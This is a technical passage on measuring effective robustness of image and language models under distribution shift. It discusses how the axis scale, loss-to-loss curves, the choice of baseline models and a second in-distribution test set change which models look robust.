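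*Accuracy on the Curve* tentatively explains the curve by suggesting that different models may act like one classifier with different thresholds for choosing a class. Raising the threshold increases accuracy on one class and decreases it on the other, usually along a curve, and the same tradeoff appears between subgroups that contain the classes in unequal shares. The derivation assumes that, once the label is known, a picture contains no further information about its subgroup. This assumption fails when the subgroup is the background of the photograph, because the background is visible in the picture.

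### Which changes leave the baseline valid

Language models provide further evidence that the training data matter more than the training method. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models at different points in training. They used loss instead of accuracy, meaning how badly a model predicts text. Its loss on one dataset, L_x, predicted its loss on another, L_y, through a curve:

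L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on a given body of text can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, the length of text it handles at once or the optimizer settings had little or no effect on this curve. Even switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which has a very different architecture, changed it only slightly. Changing the pretraining text moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one collection moved it slightly.

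The horizontal axis in these comparisons always showed loss on FineWeb-Edu, a web-text dataset that was in-distribution for only some of the models. This difference could have separated the curves, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that the choice of dataset for the axis did not affect their results.

However, ordinary training settings can sometimes move models off the line. In the wildlife photos of iWildCam-WILDS, Miller and colleagues found that weight decay, a common form of regularization, moved fine-tuned models above the trend for models without it. But the most accurate models on both test sets used no weight decay, so a higher ρ did not identify the best model here.

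For shifts like CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, an analyst can safely vary the architecture, the usual settings, the training time and the size of a random training sample. Different pretraining data, memorized label errors and a stronger link between subgroup and label can all change the trend itself. Least squares returns a slope and an intercept for any set of points, so getting a fit doesn't show that the trend is unchanged. A simple check is to plot the deliberately weakened models in a separate color and see whether they fall on the line fitted to the others, as they should.

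## How the axis scale changes which models look robust

Before fitting a baseline, an analyst has to choose a scale for the two accuracies, and the choice can move a model from one side of the baseline to the other. Recht and colleagues first fitted straight lines to raw percentages:

- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2
- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

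Both lines fit the tested models well but predict impossible accuracies elsewhere. The ImageNet line predicts a negative accuracy for any model below 18%, and the CIFAR-10 line does so below 43%. A classifier that guesses randomly among the ten CIFAR-10 classes scores about 10% on both tests. The CIFAR-10 line predicts −56% for this classifier, so its effective robustness is +66 points.

If models near 0% accuracy on one test are also near 0% on the other, and the same holds near 100%, the trend on raw axes runs through two opposite corners of the plot. The only straight line through both corners is the diagonal, where models lose no accuracy under the shift, so the trend must bend if models do lose accuracy. Miller and colleagues note that a quantity confined between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line only over a limited range.

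The logit and probit scales remove the limits at 0% and 100% by mapping them to minus and plus infinity. Any rising straight line on either scale becomes, in raw accuracy, a curve that runs from 0% on both axes to 100% on both. On the ImageNet-V2 curve of Andreassen and colleagues, an extra point of ID accuracy raises predicted OOD accuracy by 0.91 points at 55% ID accuracy, 1.15 at 75% and 1.49 at 90%. A straight line fitted to raw accuracies has the same slope at all three.

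The transformations build in the assumption that a model with a perfect ID score would also have a perfect OOD score. Wrong labels are one reason to doubt this. If a tenth of the labels in a test set are wrong, a model that recognizes every picture correctly scores about 90%, and the scale stretches the region above 90%, where scores have little to do with recognizing pictures.

### Small differences in R²

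Andreassen and colleagues compared the three scales on the replication results, to which they added several weak models. The table gives R² for each fit and, in brackets, the scatter left around the line, √(1 − R²):

| Scale | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.981 (14%) | 0.984 (13%) |
| Probit | 0.996 (6%) | 0.995 (7%) |
| Logit | 0.998 (4%) | 0.996 (6%) |

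The logit was chosen because it fitted best, although its lead over the probit is tiny. The R² values are also not strictly comparable, because each measures the share of variance explained on a different scale. Converting the predictions back into percentages and comparing the errors is safer. In the ImageNet results of Mania and Sra, R² rises only from 0.988 for the raw line to 0.998 for the probit line, but the largest error falls from 4.4 percentage points to 1.0.

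An error of a point or two matters because the scores are that small. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the highest ρ that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-V2 was 2.1. A line fitted to raw accuracies is also wrong in a systematic way. When the true trend curves upward, a straight line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, so the weakest and strongest models all look robust.

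How robust some models in the replication study look depends on the axis scale. The table compares the line Recht and colleagues fitted to raw accuracies with the line Andreassen and colleagues fitted to logit-transformed accuracies. The Fisher-vector classifier predates deep networks.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ρ, raw line (points) | ρ, logit line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
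| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | +5.3 | −1.7 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The published coefficients are rounded, which can shift the raw scores by a few tenths of a point. This hardly matters for the Fisher-vector classifier, which would be the most robust model in the table on one scale and the least robust on the other, even though its predictions and the images are the same.

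### Extending the line beyond the baseline models

The scale matters most when the model being evaluated is more accurate than every baseline. Suppose five baseline models have ID accuracies of 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75%, and their OOD accuracies lie exactly on the ImageNet-V2 logit line, at 42.4, 47.1, 52.0, 57.2 and 62.8%. An analyst who doesn't know this fits a straight line to the raw percentages.

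The raw line looks excellent. Its R² is 0.999, and it misses none of the five models by more than about 0.3 points. A probit line fitted to the same models is within 0.1 points of all five. But the three fits separate outside the range of the data:

| ID accuracy (%) | Raw line predicts (%) | Probit line predicts (%) | Logit line predicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16.7 | 21.1 | 21.9 |
| 65 | 52.3 | 52.1 | 52.0 |
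| 80 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| 90 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| 95 | 82.8 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

A new model with 90% ID accuracy and 82.3% OOD accuracy would have a ρ of zero on the logit scale, +0.8 on the probit scale and about +4.6 on the raw scale (the logit and raw fits predict 82.31% and 77.76%). The +4.6 comes entirely from the choice of axis, yet it is more than twice the 2.1 that Taori and colleagues found. The choice of axis can also make an ordinary model look less robust than it is. If the true trend were linear in raw percentages, an ordinary model with 90% ID accuracy would have 77.8% OOD accuracy, and the logit fit would give it a ρ of about −4.6.

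Bootstrapping would not reveal the problem, because the confidence band it produces assumes the shape of the trend. Even a raw line through only the two best baseline models predicts just 79.5% at 90% ID accuracy, and no resampling of the five models can give a higher prediction. The confidence band around the raw line would therefore exclude 82.3%.

Choosing between probit and logit is harder than rejecting the raw scale. Within the range of the five models, the baselines fitted on the two scales differ by less than 0.1 points. That is too small to detect with any realistic test set, since the sampling error of a single accuracy on 10,000 images is about 0.5 points. At 95% accuracy the baselines differ by about one point, which is enough to make an ordinary model look slightly robust. There is some theoretical support for the probit scale, because it makes the trend exactly straight for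 Gaussian data, but real images are not Gaussian. For a very accurate model, it is sensible to compute ρ on both scales and to distrust a score that depends on the choice of scale.

Changing the axis scale doesn't straighten every trend. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) redrew its scatter plots on the probit scale for several groups of datasets, including some from WILDS, and found that the trends did not always become straight. The same was true of the moon-shaped trends in *Accuracy on the Curve*. When a trend stays curved, fitting a curve is safer than searching for a scale that happens to give a high R².

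Some rankings don't depend on the scale. If one model has lower ID accuracy than another but equal or higher OOD accuracy, it has the higher ρ for every baseline that rises with ID accuracy. Changing the scale can then change only the size of the difference in ρ.

### Percentage points or logits

Taori and colleagues fit the line in logits but compute effective robustness, ρ, by subtracting in percentage points. They also draw their plots on logit axes, to show that gains at high accuracy represent greater progress, so a model's height above the line in a plot is in logits rather than the percentage points used for ρ.

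Suppose several models all lie 0.2 logits above the ImageNet-V2 line. Each has about 22% more right answers per wrong answer than the line predicts, because e^0.2 is 1.22. In other units their leads are very different:

| ID accuracy (%) | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | Accuracy 0.2 logits higher (%) | ρ (points) | Share of expected errors avoided (%) | Share of expected drop avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
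| 50 | 38.0 | 42.8 | 4.8 | 8 | 40 |
| 75 | 62.8 | 67.3 | 4.5 | 12 | 37 |
| 90 | 82.3 | 85.0 | 2.7 | 15 | 35 |
| 95 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 1.6 | 17 | 34 |

Percentage points and logits can also rank models in opposite orders. A model with 50% ID and 42% OOD accuracy has a ρ of 4.0 points, and one with 95% and 92% has a ρ of 1.7 points. In logits, the second model scores higher, at 0.22 compared with 0.17 for the first.

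Points are the right unit for someone who cares about the number of correct answers. Out of 1,000 shifted images, the model at 50% in the table gets 48 more right than expected, and the model at 95% gets 16 more. Logits are better for comparing methods tested on models of very different accuracy, since a method has less room to add points when few errors remain. For this particular line, an effective robustness of 0.2 logits also happens to avoid a similar share of the expected drop at every accuracy, between 34% and 40%.

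Logit estimates become less precise at high accuracy. The standard error of a logit is roughly 1/√(n·a·(1 − a)) for accuracy a on n images. With 10,000 images, this is 0.021 at 38% accuracy and 0.033 at 90%. A lead of 0.2 logits is clear at both accuracies, but a lead of 0.05 would be distinguishable from zero only at 38%, even before counting the error in ID accuracy.

### The chance level

Both transformations treat 0% as the lowest accuracy, but a classifier can usually beat that by guessing. The difference is negligible with 1,000 classes. Camelyon17's tissue slides have only two classes, so chance is 50%. The logit is zero there, which puts a model that has learned nothing in the middle of the axis. The scale stretches the region near 0%, where hardly any model will be, and barely changes the region just above 50%.

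One could first rescale accuracy so that chance becomes zero:

a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the chance level. An accuracy of 75% on a two-class task becomes 0.5, and its logit falls from 1.10 to 0. This puts the floor in the right place, but it magnifies noise near chance and has no finite value for a model at or below chance. On Camelyon17, where some models score about 50% on the new hospital's slides, an analyst would have to drop exactly the models that failed worst.

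ImageNet-A has a similar problem at its lower end, where many models score close to the chance level of 0.5%. Going from 0.2% to 1% means getting 60 more of the 7,500 images right, but it raises the logit by 1.6, as much as going from 50% to 83%. Least squares on the logit scale therefore gives a lot of weight to small differences among models that can barely do the task. This is another reason to fit separate lines on either side of the bend, as Taori and colleagues did.

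### F1 scores

Question answering raises a further problem because an answer can be partly right. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* plots F1, a word-overlap score, on logit axes for more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Among models adapted in the same way, the relationship between F1 on SQuAD and F1 on the 15 other datasets is approximately linear on these axes.

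F1 lies between 0 and 1, so the argument for stretching the ends of the axis still applies. But F1 gives partial credit, so its logit can't be read as the log of the number of right answers per wrong answer. An F1 of 0.8 could mean that 80% of the answers match the reference perfectly and the rest share no words with it, or that every answer overlaps substantially with it. The Gaussian argument for the probit doesn't carry over either, because it concerns the probability of a correct answer.

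The logit scale may also overstate gains near the top. People reach an F1 of only about 95 on SQuAD, partly because correct answers can differ in wording. A gain from 95 to 99 is about as large on the logit scale as one from 78 to 95, but it may mostly reflect a closer match to the annotators' phrasing.

The main finding about robustness is fairly safe from these objections. In-context learning means showing a language model a few solved examples in its input without any further training. The best model on SQuAD, which was fully fine-tuned, scored more than 10 points higher on that in-distribution test than the best in-context model, but about the same on the other, out-of-distribution datasets. The in-context model is therefore more robust on any reasonable scale.

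### Loss instead of accuracy

Language models are often compared by loss, which needs a different transformation. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Lower loss is better. Loss has no upper limit, and its lower limit is above zero because text is not perfectly predictable.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, proposed the curve that Mayilvahanan and colleagues later fitted to their checkpoints:

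L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Subtracting the lowest reachable losses, E_x and E_y, leaves the excess loss on each dataset, the part that better training could still remove. Taking logarithms then gives a straight line:

ln(L_y − E_y) ≈ κ·ln(L_x − E_x) + ln K

This does for loss what the logit does for accuracy. The slope is κ and the intercept is ln K.

The form follows from a scaling law, a formula for loss in terms of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use

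L = E + s^β, where s = (A/N)^(α/β) + B/D

Here s measures how far the model is from having unlimited size and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. If the excess loss on each dataset is a constant times a power of the same s, then eliminating s gives one excess loss as a constant times a power of the other. This is similar to the hardness model for images, where eliminating skill leaves a line relating two accuracies.

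The exponent κ determines the shape. Each halving of the excess loss on x multiplies the excess loss on y by 2^(−κ). If κ is 1, the two losses are related by a straight line without any logarithms. If it is above 1, improvements on x bring less and less on y, and if it is below 1 they bring more and more. With K = 1, reducing the excess loss on x by 0.1 has these effects on y:

| Change in excess loss on x | Reduction on y if κ = 2 | Reduction on y if κ = 0.5 |
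|---|---|---|
| From 1.0 to 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| From 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six datasets and found both shapes. Models trained on English web text had diminishing returns on computer code, presumably because even knowing English very well helps only so much with code. On multiple-choice tests, κ was often below 1. The curves also predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times as much computation as any used in the fits. This supports extrapolation much more strongly than a good fit within the fitted range does. The accuracy lines have not been tested as directly at the top of their scale.

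The weak point is that E_x and E_y, the lowest possible losses, have to be estimated by extrapolation, whereas accuracy has known limits of 0% and 100%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate E by first fitting a scaling law to each loss, using 200 to 800 checkpoints per configuration. Errors in E matter most for the best models. Raising the estimate from 2.00 to 2.05 halves the excess loss of a model with a loss of 2.10, but reduces it by only 2.5% for a model with a loss of 4.00. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that these errors explain many of the cases where the curves fail. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that some curves fit less well at high loss, early in training.

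Loss is clearly more useful than accuracy when a model scores near chance. Mamba, one of the architectures tested, never did better than guessing on the ARC-Challenge science questions, but its loss on the correct answers still followed the curve. But loss can't replace accuracy, because a model can give the correct answer a higher probability than another model does and still rank a wrong answer first.

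Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how much each change moves the curves by computing the area between them from 0 to 2 bits per byte, a version of the loss that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Changing the pretraining data gave an area of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for the architecture and 0.01 for the tokenizer. Four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens, illustrate these effects. C4 and The Pile are two large text collections (the models used a version of The Pile without copyrighted material), and HellaSwag and MMLU are multiple-choice tests.

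| Pretraining data | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 |

All four models have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu. On HellaSwag, the architecture makes almost no difference, while training on C4 lowers the loss by about 0.3. On MMLU, the architecture matters somewhat more, with a gap of 0.29 between the two C4 models, but the training data matter even more, and the models trained on The Pile have lower loss. Against a baseline fitted to models trained on The Pile, the C4 models would look robust on HellaSwag and fragile on MMLU.

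## How the choice of baseline models changes which models look robust

An effective robustness score compares a model with a population of other models, so changing the population changes the score. The definition of ρ leaves the population open, and researchers have filled it in differently:

| Study | Baseline models | Models left out of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Standard models trained on the usual ImageNet training set | Models with a robustness method or much more data |
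| Miller and colleagues | Models of any type trained only on ID data | Pretrained and zero-shot models |
| *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* | Language models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD | Models adapted with a few examples or none |

These baselines treat pretraining in opposite ways. The question-answering baseline consists of models that were all pretrained on large text collections before fine-tuning on SQuAD, while the ImageNet baseline excludes a network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures. A ρ of zero therefore means "no better than other pretrained models" in question answering and "no better than models without extra data" in image classification.

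The choice of baseline doesn't affect comparisons between models with the same ID accuracy, because their ρ scores differ by exactly as much as their OOD accuracies. Refitting the question-answering line to models given examples only in their input would bring those models' average ρ to about zero and make the fully fine-tuned models look fragile, but the gap between two models with equal SQuAD scores would stay the same. The baseline matters when interpreting the sign of a single ρ or comparing models with different ID accuracies.

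Taori and colleagues warn that the expected accuracy under shift may depend on more than in-distribution accuracy, for example on the architecture. On ImageNet-V2, the architecture mattered very little. Pretraining matters more, at least on some datasets.

### Two lines for wildlife photos

The clearest case is iWildCam-WILDS, where Miller and colleagues needed one line for networks pretrained on ImageNet (R² of 0.881) and another for networks trained from scratch (0.536).

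Suppose that for a model with an ID score of 45, the from-scratch line predicts an OOD score of 30 and the pretrained line predicts 36. A pretrained model with that ID score and an OOD score of 36 has a ρ of +6 against the from-scratch line and zero against the pretrained line. A from-scratch model with the same ID score and an OOD score of 30 has a ρ of zero against the from-scratch line and −6 against the pretrained line. Both values are correct for each model. The +6 is evidence that pretraining helps, but not that anything else the developer did to that particular model helped.

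Weight decay moves fine-tuned networks upward, so a network trained with it could look robust against the other fine-tuned networks but ordinary against those trained with the same weight decay. For the from-scratch networks, measurement error was too large for Miller and colleagues to tell whether weight decay had any effect. The from-scratch line has an R² of 0.536, so it predicts individual models' scores poorly, and a small positive ρ against it is weak evidence of robustness.

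Pretraining doesn't always put models on a separate line. On CIFAR-10.2 and on the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS, fine-tuned ImageNet networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch but lay on the same line. Miller and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that ImageNet's variety of camera angles helps a network classify images from new wildlife cameras but is less useful for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. Whether pretrained and from-scratch models can be pooled depends on the shift, so an analyst has to plot the two groups separately to find out.

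The same experiments included models not trained on CIFAR-10. ImageNet networks can classify CIFAR-10 pictures zero-shot because each of the ten classes corresponds to one or more ImageNet classes. These networks lay clearly above the line for CIFAR-10 models and closer to the diagonal, where a model loses no accuracy. Two CLIP models used zero-shot lay only slightly above the line. Networks trained on ImageNet pictures of just the ten classes were also above the line, but by less than the zero-shot ImageNet networks.

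A small drop from ID to OOD accuracy is weaker evidence of robustness for a network trained only on ImageNet than for one trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is also out of distribution for the ImageNet network, so the network's "ID accuracy" and OOD accuracy are both measured on shifted test sets.

### Exchanging the ID test set

Shi and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million Flickr images with text. They changed the ID test set but kept ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set.

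YFCC has no class labels, so they had to build a test set for it. They labeled the pictures by matching users' tags with ImageNet class names, without human checking, and kept only pictures whose tags matched exactly one class. They then held out 50 pictures from each class that had at least 100 labeled pictures, which gave a test set of 22,550 pictures in 451 classes.

With ImageNet as the ID test set, the line for YFCC models lay above the line for ImageNet models except at very low accuracies, so the YFCC models looked robust, as earlier studies had reported. When YFCC was the ID test set instead, the line for ImageNet models was mostly higher, and those models looked robust. Both plots used the same models and the same ImageNet-V2 accuracies.

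A model tends to do worse on test pictures that differ from its training data. If its "ID" accuracy is measured on those pictures, the baseline predicts a lower OOD accuracy, which the model can more easily exceed. The effect doesn't always reverse the ranking. On ImageNet-R, the YFCC models looked better at equal ImageNet accuracy, but the two groups were about level at equal YFCC accuracy.

### A baseline with two ID test sets

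Shi and colleagues propose using both accuracies at once. If x is a model's accuracy on the first ID test set and y is its accuracy on the second, the baseline is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

and effective robustness becomes

ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

Least squares fits the two weights and the intercept. On logit axes, the baseline is now a plane instead of a line, and a model scores above zero only if it lies above the plane.

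An invented example shows how models on a single plane can produce the contradictory plots. Let w_x = 0.6, w_y = 0.3 and b = −0.4, and suppose that these four models lie exactly on the plane:

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | YFCC accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50.0 | 37.8 | 36.6 |
| YFCC | 50.0 | 62.2 | 43.8 |
| ImageNet | 62.2 | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| YFCC | 37.8 | 50.0 | 33.2 |

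All four models have a ρ of zero. But among those with 50% ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC model is 7 points more accurate under the shift, and among those with 50% YFCC accuracy, the ImageNet model is 14 points more accurate. This happens whenever both weights are positive and each group does relatively well on its own kind of data. At equal ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC model has higher YFCC accuracy, which also helps predict the OOD result but isn't included in the one-variable baseline.

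To fit a plane, an analyst needs models with many different combinations of the two accuracies. Shi and colleagues trained models on 5% to 50% of each dataset, and others on mixtures of the two datasets in various proportions. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this gave 21 models trained on CIFAR-10, 89 trained on ImageNet and 38 trained on mixtures. They fitted both kinds of baseline to all 148 models together. The table gives the result with CIFAR-10 alone as the ID test set, followed by the result with both:

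| Shifted test set | R² | Average error of the prediction (points) | Mean ρ of ImageNet models | Mean ρ of CIFAR-10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.996 → 0.997 | 1.07 → 0.93 | +1.05 → +0.10 | −1.68 → −1.43 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.981 → 0.996 | 2.22 → 0.95 | +3.91 → +0.56 | −1.65 → −0.76 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.978 → 0.990 | 2.41 → 1.49 | +2.77 → −0.52 | −0.96 → −0.08 |

On CIFAR-10.2, adding the second ID test set removes most of the ImageNet models' apparent advantage. The average error more than halves, which is a large gain for one extra coefficient, although some improvement in fit was expected because adding a variable to a least-squares fit can't lower R².

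Both the baseline models and the number of ID test sets changed here. Miller and colleagues compare zero-shot ImageNet networks with a line fitted to models trained on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 models have effective robustness near zero. In the pooled fit, the CIFAR-10 models average −1.65 on CIFAR-10.2 because the ImageNet models raise the line. The ImageNet models would probably score higher than 3.91 against a line fitted to CIFAR-10 models alone.

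### What happens to CLIP models

The largest changes come from models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures. Shi and colleagues trained 14 CLIP models on 15 million of these pictures and compared them with 37 ImageNet models and 56 models trained on mixtures. On ImageNet-R, a single line through all 107 models had an R² of 0.216. Using a LAION test set as a second in-distribution set raised R² to 0.982.

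| Shifted test set | Mean ρ of LAION models, one ID test set | Mean ρ of LAION models, two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 |

With an R² of 0.216, the pooled line fits too poorly to serve as a baseline. The ImageNet models' effective robustness on ImageNet-R averaged −9.45 against it, although a line fitted to them alone would put them near zero. Earlier studies of CLIP avoided this problem by fitting the line only to ImageNet models, which makes the CLIP models' scores even higher.

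The plane was fitted partly to these LAION models, so it is not very surprising that they lie near it. Models from outside the fit provide a better test. Shi and colleagues downloaded CLIP models that the OpenCLIP project had trained on LAION-400M, a larger version of the same collection. These models scored +39.8 on ImageNet-R and +38.9 on ImageNet-Sketch against the one-variable baseline, but +7.5 and −1.3 against the plane. The plane therefore explains most of their advantage, even though they had a different architecture and more than 25 times as much training data. The remaining 7.5 points on ImageNet-R are still a big score by the usual standards.

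The plane doesn't fit every kind of model equally well. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their LAION models on ImageNet, the average error on ImageNet-Sketch was 7.5 points with two ID test sets and 4.8 with one. SLIP, a method that adds a training task using images without text, still had an average ρ of 3.2 on YFCC. Shi and colleagues decline to call SLIP robust because the altered images it trains on may amount to a different training distribution that neither ID test set represents.

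More generally, the method works only if the analyst knows what each model trained on and has test images from the same source. OpenAI has not released the training data for its original CLIP models, so nobody can compute this version of ρ for them directly. Comparing more than two training sets would also require more ID test sets and many more baseline models.

Even when the training data are public, adding a second ID test set has a drawback, because it can change the ranking of models trained on the same dataset, for which one ID test set is enough. Shi and colleagues ranked such models by both versions of ρ and measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.1, but on ImageNet-V2 it was 0.03 for YFCC models and −0.49 for LAION models. The YFCC and LAION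 models differ by so little on ImageNet-V2 that their order may be mostly noise. Shi and colleagues don't intend the version with two test sets to replace the usual score for models with the same training data.

### Whether the second test set removes real robustness

One can object that this method controls for what makes CLIP robust. A study of smoking and lung cancer that controlled for tar in people's lungs would underestimate the harm of smoking, because tar is one of the ways smoking causes cancer. Similarly, training on varied web pictures may make a model robust by teaching it to recognize drawings, unusual angles and odd backgrounds. Accuracy on held-out web pictures partly measures those abilities, so a baseline that includes it will predict the model's accuracy under the shift, and ρ will be small.

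The Gaussian model of the shift makes the objection precise. There, a classifier with weights θ beats the line if θ points partly along the shift direction Δ. Add a second ID test set whose class centers are at μ + λΔ and −(μ + λΔ), with the same noise as the first. The classifier's accuracies on the two sets then satisfy

probit(acc₂) = probit(acc₁) + (λ/σ)·(θ/‖θ‖)ᵀΔ

The difference between the two probits reveals how far θ points along Δ. Substituting this into the formula for OOD accuracy gives

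probit(acc_ood) = (α/γ)·probit(acc₁) + (κ/(γλ))·[probit(acc₂) − probit(acc₁)]

Every linear classifier lies exactly on this plane, however robust it is. The pretrained classifier in the earlier example had 90% ID accuracy and 91.5% OOD accuracy, compared with the 81.5% the line predicted. Its ρ is +10 points with one ID test set and zero with two, even though it loses no accuracy under the shift.

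Shi and colleagues partly anticipate this. They assume that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION pictures are all fairly similar compared with a set made entirely of sketches, so accuracy on any of them measures ordinary skill. If that is right, adding the second test set corrects an unfair comparison without hiding any real robustness. But they did not examine how differences between the ID test sets affect the result, and they acknowledge that the "shifted" sets may be more familiar to models pretrained on huge datasets. Web pictures presumably include plenty of drawings. The one-variable scores on ImageNet-Sketch are consistent with this, at +8.7 for the LAION models and only +1.9 for the YFCC models, which were trained on pictures from a photo site.

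So the two versions of ρ suit different claims. Someone choosing between an ImageNet model and a CLIP model of equal ImageNet accuracy has good reason to expect the CLIP model to do better on sketches, and the plane doesn't change that. But testing whether learning from captions itself makes models robust requires controlling for the pictures they learned from. The results of Shi and colleagues are strong evidence that it doesn't for models trained on YFCC and LAION, but much weaker evidence against the view that broad training data make models more robust.

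### Scores defined as a ratio

Some researchers avoid fitting a baseline by dividing OOD accuracy by ID accuracy. A model with 80% ID accuracy and 60% OOD accuracy then scores 0.75. Computing this score requires no other models, but treating a constant ratio c as ordinary amounts to using the baseline β(x) = c·x.

Real models don't follow that baseline. On the ImageNet-V2 line of Andreassen and colleagues, a model with 50% ID accuracy should reach 38.0% on ImageNet-V2, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio rises to 0.86 at 80% ID accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. All these models have zero effective robustness (ρ), but the more accurate ones look more robust when measured by the ratio.

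*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* shows how much can depend on this choice. The study trained small image networks on 100 ImageNet classes in three ways: from scratch, by fine-tuning a pretrained network, and by attention transfer. In attention transfer, a new network with random starting weights learns to copy a pretrained network's attention maps, which record the parts of a picture that the network combines at each step. The study uses "effective robustness" to mean a ratio, and states that this differs from the usual definition.

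A rule ended most runs once accuracy stopped improving, so they differed in length. Across 15 attention-transfer runs, including 12 with an added penalty on the attention maps, the average ratio over four shifted test sets rose with the length of training, with a correlation of 0.978. That looks like very strong evidence that robustness develops late. An appendix then repeats the analysis with the distance from a fitted probit line, for three sets of baseline models:

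| Score | Correlation with training length | Lead of fine-tuning over attention transfer, in three pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of OOD to ID accuracy | +0.978 | +0.0575, +0.0323, +0.0181 |
| Distance from a line fitted to all 24 models | −0.562 | −0.0181, −0.0122, +0.0525 |
| Distance from a line fitted to fine-tuned and from-scratch models | −0.854 | −0.0841, −0.0464, +0.0421 |
| The same, with attention-transfer models without the penalty added to the fit | −0.689 | −0.0335, −0.0255, +0.0515 |

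The leads in the first row are differences between ratios and the others are in probit units, so only their signs can be compared across rows. Longer training now goes with less robustness, and fine-tuning no longer leads in two of the three pairs.

One of the runs shows how the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy can rise while ρ falls. It stopped after 145 passes through the data, with 82.5% ID accuracy and 32.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. A rerun that continued to 300 passes reached 88.5% and 39.4%, which raised the ratio from 0.40 to 0.44. A probit line fitted to the published Sketch results of the three fine-tuned and three from-scratch models predicts 21.6% for the shorter run and 36.9% for the longer one. Relative to this line, ρ fell from +11.1 points to +2.4, because the predicted accuracy rose by 15 points while the actual OOD accuracy rose by almost 7.

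There is good reason to distrust that prediction too. The three from-scratch models have ID accuracies of 84.6% to 85.0%, and the three fine-tuned models 89.0% to 89.3%. With no models in between, the line's slope of 1.70 on the probit scale mainly reflects the difference between the two training methods. If pretraining makes models more robust, as it seems to on iWildCam, the line is too steep to show what extra accuracy alone would bring. The slope between the two stages of the attention-transfer run is only 0.67. The shorter run is also less accurate than any of the six models, so its prediction is an extrapolation.

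Even all 24 models are too few to settle the fit, a limitation stated in the study, and this check was added only after the main analysis. The sign is negative for all three baselines, which is some evidence about direction, but the baselines aren't independent because each includes the same six fine-tuned and from-scratch models. This evidence doesn't justify replacing "robustness rises with training" with "robustness falls with training."

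The study's main comparison avoids the problem because it matches fine-tuned and attention-transfer models at nearly equal ID accuracy, where the ratio and ρ must rank them in the same order. At about 88% ID accuracy, the ratios in each of the three pairs differed by less than 0.005. The earlier gap between the methods was therefore largely due to stopping attention transfer too early, under either definition.

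### What a baseline needs

A wide range of ID accuracies is worth more than a large number of similar models. If models scatter around the line with standard deviation s, the standard error of its slope is

s / √(Σ(u − ū)²)

where u is a model's transformed ID accuracy and ū is the average. Suppose s is 0.05 on the probit scale and 24 models are evenly spaced on that scale between 82.5% and 89.3%. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.11. If the same 24 models ran from 40% to 90%, it would be 0.02. To get that precision within the narrow range, an analyst would need about 600 models. The range should also include the accuracy of the model being judged.

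Number matters more when the model being judged is itself part of the baseline, because it pulls the line toward itself. On the transformed scale, its distance from the fitted line is (1 − h) times its distance from a line fitted without it, where

h = 1/n + (u − ū)² / Σ(u − ū)²

and n is the number of baseline models. In the six-model baseline above, h is between 0.31 and 0.37, so each model hides about a third of its own deviation. With 78 models, h averages under 3%. Leaving the model out of its own baseline removes the problem entirely.

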